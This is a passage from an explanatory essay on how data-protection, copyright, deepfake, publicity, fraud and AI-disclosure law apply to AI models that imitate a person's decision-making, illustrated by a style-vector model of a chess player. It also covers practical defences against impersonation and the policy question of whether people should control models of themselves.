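Denmark's proposed protection against deepfakes isn't in force either. The 2025 draft was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill only on 8 October 2026 and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The bill would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without their consent, and would give artists similar protection for their performances.

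The 2025 draft, as summarised on the legal site Mondaq, protects "personal, physical characteristics". Anna's way of playing chess isn't physical, and she isn't a performing artist. The IPKat's *Deepfakes* says the draft restricts publication, not creation, so it wouldn't stop someone from making even a perfect video double of Anna and practising on it at home. An imitation counts as realistic if people are likely to confuse it with the real person.

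The bill would still allow satire, parody and political criticism, except for misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and would leave it to the courts. Large platforms would only have to block illegal imitations within Denmark, so people elsewhere could still see them, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The Netherlands also has a proposal on deepfakes. *The Dutch and Danish proposals for legislation on deepfakes* (Visser, 2026) compares the two.

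### Copyright does not cover style

Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but not the idea itself or a method of doing something. Chess moves are facts about a game, and in 2016 a federal judge in New York refused to stop websites from publishing the moves of the world championship match while it was being played. Lichess has put its game database in the public domain, so copyright doesn't prevent anyone from training a model on Anna's games.

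A person owns the copyright in her e-mails and essays. Whether a company may train on them without permission is a separate dispute from whether it may imitate her. A model that repeats her sentences, as Gemini did with hundreds of sentences from Amazon reviews, may infringe her copyright. Writing new sentences in her style, or reaching the conclusions she would have reached, usually doesn't. The US Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas in July 2024 but advised against extending it to artistic style.

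### Is a style vector personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, comes much closer to covering how a person makes decisions. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and that information needn't be private or physical. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court ruled that a candidate's written exam answers were personal data, partly because they can reflect the candidate's thought processes and judgement. The same reasoning should apply to a record of Anna's moves and to a style vector computed from it.

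In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on when an AI model itself contains personal data. Some models trained on personal data can count as anonymous if there is very little chance of anyone extracting that data. The board excludes models designed to reproduce a particular person, such as one fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice. The same reasoning seems to apply to a vector fitted to mimic Anna's choices.

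Removing her name probably wouldn't make the vector anonymous. Data remain personal if someone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and matching a stored vector to public games is easy and fairly reliable. The vector might also be biometric data, which includes behavioural characteristics that allow unique identification. The strictest rules on biometric data apply only when the purpose is to identify someone, so they could cover a service that identifies the people behind anonymous chess accounts but probably not one that imitates players.

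However, the GDPR doesn't always require consent. A company can also rely on a "legitimate interest" if it needs the data for that purpose and the person's interests don't outweigh the company's. The company normally has to tell Anna what it is doing. If she objects, it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue, and she can then ask it to erase her data. There are exceptions for research and free expression. A regulator would probably be stricter about a commercial model of a private club player than about a research model of a world champion.

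The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities, so it probably doesn't cover someone who fits a vector to a friend's games at home for fun. A rival preparing for an amateur tournament might claim the same exemption.

California's privacy law also counts as personal information the inferences that a business uses to profile someone's preferences, behaviour or abilities, which describes a style vector fairly well. But the law applies only to larger businesses and data brokers. Its right to deletion covers only data that the business collected from the person, so it probably doesn't cover a vector computed from games downloaded elsewhere.

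### Rules against deception

The disclosure duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act apply from 2 August 2026. Companies must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines deepfakes as images, audio or video, so a text-only twin isn't one. None of these duties requires the consent of the person being imitated, so a company that clearly labels its model of Anna complies with them even if she objects to it.

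Fraud laws apply regardless of which part of a person an impostor copies. The US wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property by false pretences through electronic communications. A criminal who poses as another person to get money is committing fraud, however accurate the model writing the messages is. California also makes it a crime to credibly impersonate a real person online without consent in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone.

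The US Federal Trade Commission has had a rule against impersonation since April 2024, but as adopted it covers only people who pose as businesses or government bodies. The commission proposed extending it to people who pose as other individuals. That extension wouldn't affect a salesman who rehearses on a model of a customer and then calls the customer under his own name.

### One chess model, with and without a name

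Suppose a company downloads Anna's public games, fits a style vector to them and sells access to the model under her full name. She complains, so the company renames it "Attacking player, rated 1500" and changes nothing else.

| Rule | Sold under Anna's name | Sold without her name |
|---|---|---|
| US state publicity law | Probably applies, unless free speech protects the use | Applies only if people still recognise her |
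| NO FAKES Act and Danish bill (neither in force) | Would not apply | Would not apply |
| Copyright | No claim over the moves or the style | No claim |
| GDPR | Applies, but may not require consent | Probably still applies |
| EU AI Act | Users must know they are playing a program | The same |
| Fraud law | Applies if someone uses the model to cheat people | The same |

The publicity claim is uncertain because US courts have reached different results in similar cases. In 2007, an appeals court let a fantasy baseball company use players' names and statistics without a licence, largely because this information was already public. In 2013, two other appeals courts let college athletes pursue claims against Electronic Arts, whose video games included players with the athletes' physical features and jersey numbers, partly because the games showed the athletes doing what they were famous for. A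 model of Anna playing chess also shows her doing what she is famous for, but it uses only public records, as in the baseball case.

The athletes' names didn't appear in those games, so leaving out a name isn't always enough to avoid a claim. If the company called its model "the women's champion of Springfield", many local players would know who that was. With a generic title, Anna's publicity claim would be very weak. The GDPR could still help her if the company is based in the EU, or if she lives there and the company monitors her behaviour, but it doesn't apply if she and the company are both in Ohio.

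Renaming the model protects Anna's reputation, because users can't blame her for its blunders. It does much less to stop opponents from practicing against the model to prepare for her, since it plays exactly as it did before and some people may know that the company used her games.

### Lawsuits and company terms

Lawsuits so far have mostly concerned names and voices. In 2025, a federal judge in New York let two voice actors pursue publicity and consumer-protection claims against Lovo, a company they accuse of selling clones of their voices. The judge dismissed their claim that the clones themselves infringed copyright.

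Two disputes came closer to addressing the imitation of a person's thinking. In January 2024, the estate of the comedian George Carlin sued the makers of a podcast that had released an hour of new comedy imitating his voice and style. The parties settled in April and the podcast removed the recording, so no court decided whether copying Carlin's comic outlook was unlawful. Julia Angwin's suit over Grammarly's "expert review" concerns something like professional judgement. However, Grammarly put real people's names on its advice, so a court could decide the case without considering whether the advice resembled their own.

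AI companies' terms also focus on deception. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Anthropic's 2025 policy forbids using its models to convince people that they are talking to a human when they aren't. Neither rule clearly covers a user who privately asks a model to predict how a named manager would respond to a request for a raise.

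Terms are also hard to enforce once people can run a model on their own computers. Meta's licence for Llama forbids impersonating someone without consent, but Meta can't see what people do with a copy they have downloaded. The most convincing imitation in *IMPersona* used a small version of Llama. A personal chess model doesn't require an AI company's service.

### What practical defences can stop

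The best protection against impersonation is probably to confirm requests through a second channel. If Anna seems to have written to ask for money, the recipient can call her on a number they already had. This works however good the imitation is, because the recipient doesn't have to notice anything wrong with it. Judging by feel is much less reliable. Acquaintances in *IMPersona* sometimes took the real person for an AI, so people who judge this way will reject some genuine messages as well as accept some false ones.

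The second channel has to be independent of the first. If the impostor supplies the phone number or has taken over several of Anna's accounts, calling or writing back doesn't confirm her identity. The people posing as US officials tried early on to move their targets to an encrypted app, which would keep the conversation on a channel they controlled.

An agreed secret can work when there is no time for a call. The Ferrari executive who asked his caller about a book used shared knowledge this way, although the two apparently hadn't agreed on the question beforehand. Shared memories are becoming a weaker test because a model can search old messages. A phrase agreed in person and never written down is safer. Anyone who learns the phrase can use it, so people should change it after saying it where others could hear.

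Labels help people who want to be honest. Provenance records, which use digital signatures to show where a file came from and how it was edited, can also prove that a recording is genuine. But an impostor will leave the label off, and most authentic messages don't have one, so a missing label is little evidence of impersonation. Copying and pasting plain text removes any attached record. Labels also do nothing about private rehearsal, because only the operator would see them, and the operator already knows that the model isn't Anna.

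Limiting access to behavioural records could make rehearsal harder, but the limits would have to be very strict. A platform that let strangers download only twenty of Anna's games would hardly protect her, because Maia4All gets most of its improvement from the first twenty. Stopping bulk downloads of everyone's games could have done more, because the method also needs prototype players with long records. It is too late for that in chess, because the records are public and people have already trained models on them.

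Access limits make more sense for records that aren't public yet, such as a hospital's treatment decisions or a company's internal messages. Without many other people's records, a creator would find it harder to build a model of a new person from little data. But the same limits would also keep out researchers who want to find out why doctors make mistakes.

The effect of deleting a player's vector depends on how the creator built the model. In Maia4All, fitting a newcomer changes only that player's vector, so deleting it removes everything the model learned from them. If Anna was one of the prototypes, her games also shaped the shared weights, and other players' vectors may have started partly from hers. To remove her influence completely, the creator would have to retrain the shared model and refit those players. In Omi and colleagues' system, modeling all 47,864 players took seven days,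 which a company could do occasionally but not after every request.

The influence that remains in the shared weights is probably a minor problem, because the system can't easily play as Anna without her vector. Deletion affects only one company's copy, which is a bigger problem. Anyone else who has the shared model and her public games can fit a new vector within seconds.

### Should people control models of how they decide?

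Under current law, Anna's protection depends mostly on what the seller calls the model, even though the ability to predict her comes from the vector. This mismatch is a good argument for a stronger right. People who play in public agree to let others watch, but few expect a company to rent out an opponent that plays like them. Bukingolts adds that doing something isn't justified just because no law forbids it.

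At least one country, France, directly restricts the modeling of decisions. Since 2019, French law has prohibited reusing judges' names to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with penalties of up to five years in prison. The ban applies even if nobody impersonates the judge and all the judgments are public, so it covers much of what the publicity and deepfake laws leave out.

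The French law also shows that such a right can block scrutiny of public officials. Judges hold public power, and citizens have good reason to ask whether one asylum judge refuses far more applications than colleagues with similar cases. A researcher who compared named judges in this way would risk prosecution. Extending the right to politicians, police officers and doctors in public hospitals would cause the same problem, because their decisions affect people who can't choose someone else.

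Copying can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. A rival who studies Anna's games may note that she likes to push her edge pawn. Fitting a vector to her games is faster and more systematic, but it uses the same evidence for the same purpose. A law that banned the vector and allowed the notes would have to specify how much automation is allowed.

It would also be hard to decide which habits are specific to one person. Carlson's averages for rating bands suggest that much of what a model of Anna captures is common to everyone at her level. A court would have to compare the model's accuracy with that of a good population model and decide how much extra accuracy counts as copying her. If the threshold were low, people could claim rights over choices that thousands of others also make.

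Some critics accept the aim of protecting people but object to treating identity as property. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) argue that copyright exists to encourage creative work, which makes it the wrong framework for protecting someone's identity. Communia's *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar objection and reports that the Commission shared several of its concerns. The objection is even stronger for behaviour, since nobody needs a financial reward to develop habits. Property can also be sold or licensed, so an employer could require new staff to license models of their judgement, then keep using the models after they leave. Limits on licences like those in the NO FAKES Act would reduce this danger but not remove it.

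These objections are strong reasons not to let people own a style, but weaker reasons not to regulate particular uses. A law could require consent before a company trains a model on someone's private messages, or before it offers others a model fitted to a private individual, with or without the person's name. Exceptions could cover research, parody, criticism and the official acts of people in public office. Such a law would apply to both versions of the company's model of Anna. Her rivals could still study her games, and they could still fit a vector at home and practise against it, because a ban on that would be almost impossible to enforce without inspecting people's computers.
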